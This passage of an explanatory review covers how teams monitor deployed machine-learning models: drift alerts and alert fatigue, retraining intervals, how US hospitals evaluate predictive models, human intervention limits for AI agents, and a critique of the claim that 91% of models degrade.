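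Most groups could therefore see that predictions had changed, but few had a map to help them trace the cause. One group spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the system that imported source data. In six of the seven groups, damaged or missing data was the main internal fault.

Participants also found it hard to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, since the numbers "naturally go up or down", as one put it. Teams often asked business analysts whether a sales campaign or supply problem explained a change. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". An analyst may know about a campaign that no drift test could infer from the data, but this approach depends on the right person noticing the change.

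One group reduced false alarms by treating a shift as important only if several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. Meta's GATE also combines signals, but its method is more elaborate.

Automatic retraining caused trouble for the same group. When a temporary event entered the training data, the model adapted to it and then performed worse once the event ended.

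Even true outcomes can be hard to interpret. If a bank blocks a payment as fraudulent, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine. Two groups dealt with this by not acting on the model's score in a small share of cases. Others couldn't do this because of regulation or the possible losses.

Leest and colleagues also looked for research methods that record knowledge about the outside world, such as causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence others) and models of how known events change the data. None of the participants had such a method in production. This is unusually direct evidence of non-adoption, but only for this family of methods. Several groups did compare distributions over time, as a drift detector does.

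The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not inspect dashboards, alert settings or incident records. A team may have forgotten an alarm it silenced a year earlier.

### How engineers treat alerts and retraining

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about what happens after an alarm. It draws on earlier interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, recruited in 2021 and 2022, who worked on products such as self-driving cars, advertising and banking software. Shreya Shankar, the first author, also led the study of GATE at Meta.

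Half of the engineers described setting alerts on individual features and predictions. Most of the checks were simple, such as limits on values, the share of missing data, or whether the expected columns were present. People got tired of too many false alarms and silenced alerts. An engineer who worked on recommender systems said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. That engineer could recall only one alert in years that had justified getting up at night.

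The 90% is one person's estimate, and an alert that can wait is not necessarily false. Experienced engineers often preferred to keep alerts on and sort through them, because they could learn something about the system even from a false alarm if they knew its usual patterns. New engineers didn't know those patterns. One advertising team had them shadow a colleague first, since they tended to panic during their first two turns on call. The same company was working on a model that would show or hide an alert based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones.

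Setting the threshold was harder than computing the metric. An engineer at a cloud-computing company said nobody knew what values should trigger an alert. Staff turnover made this worse, because a new engineer often couldn't tell why a predecessor had chosen a threshold.

None of the 18 engineers reported a scientific procedure for deciding how often to retrain. Their intervals ranged from an hour to several months. One engineer described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another's team started a new training run every three or four hours, as soon as the last one finished. A third retrained daily so that nobody had to worry about an outdated model.

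Retraining on a fixed schedule works without a drift detector but still requires fresh labels. Six engineers said labels arrived late, and one waited at least two weeks and sometimes never got them. Teams added hand-written rules or went back to an older or simpler model to restore service quickly after a fault. The rules tended to accumulate because removing one could cause a new failure.

The researchers stopped recruiting when further interviews produced few new themes. That is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but it can't show how common each one is. The 2026 review includes the survey, the focus groups and these interviews among its 94 sources, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

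### Hospitals and AI agents

Better figures are available for hospitals because an established national survey covers them. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, used the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated it for bias.

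About four in ten hospitals with predictive models therefore reported no local test of accuracy. Such a test can reveal poor performance, as when Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis Model gave a much lower AUROC than the developer had reported. Hospitals that did report a test may have run only one, before launch. The survey doesn't show how many hospitals keep checking, use a drift detector or pause a model's alerts.

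For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the closest equivalent is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 case studies. In 68% of cases, agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Limiting the number of steps is a form of deferral that needs no uncertainty estimate. It also makes the human workload easier to predict than Waymo's requests for help, which surged during a blackout. The study doesn't show whether reviewers catch most errors or start approving results without reading them. Its figures are a year old, and agents have improved quickly since then.

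### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Articles about monitoring often state that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. The figure comes from *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, in which Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They tested the models on later data without retraining them, and quality degraded over time in 91% of cases.

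The experiment supports the conclusion that a model trained once on changing data will usually get worse. It doesn't show that 91% of deployed models are failing, because the researchers didn't sample deployed models and many companies retrain theirs regularly. The cases also aren't independent, since four models trained on the same dataset face the same changes. The figure counts any degradation that met the researchers' criteria, even though some of it may be too small to matter to a particular business.

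It also doesn't measure how often robustness methods fail. A drift detector might have caught many of these declines, or it might have raised so many other alarms that nobody noticed the relevant ones.

### What no survey measures

None of the surveys described here reports how often teams disable a detector, raise its threshold or stop reading its alarms, or how many alarms teams receive and how many are correct. The surveys also don't give the share of production models that have an OOD detector or an uncertainty estimate beyond the model's usual output.

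Asking people whether they monitor can hide the problem. A respondent whose team ignores every alert would still count among the 77% who monitor. Someone who joined after a colleague switched off a detector might not know it had existed.

Alert logs and configuration histories would be better evidence. Researchers could randomly sample detectors running on a given date, then check a year later which were still on, which had changed thresholds and which of their alarms had led to action. If a fifth had been disabled, about 250 detectors would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, but researchers would need a larger sample if many of the detectors came from the same company.

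The sample size is manageable, but nobody keeps a public list of deployed detectors to sample from, and the companies own the logs. Hospitals may be the best place to start, because researchers already survey them nationally and many use models from the same vendor.
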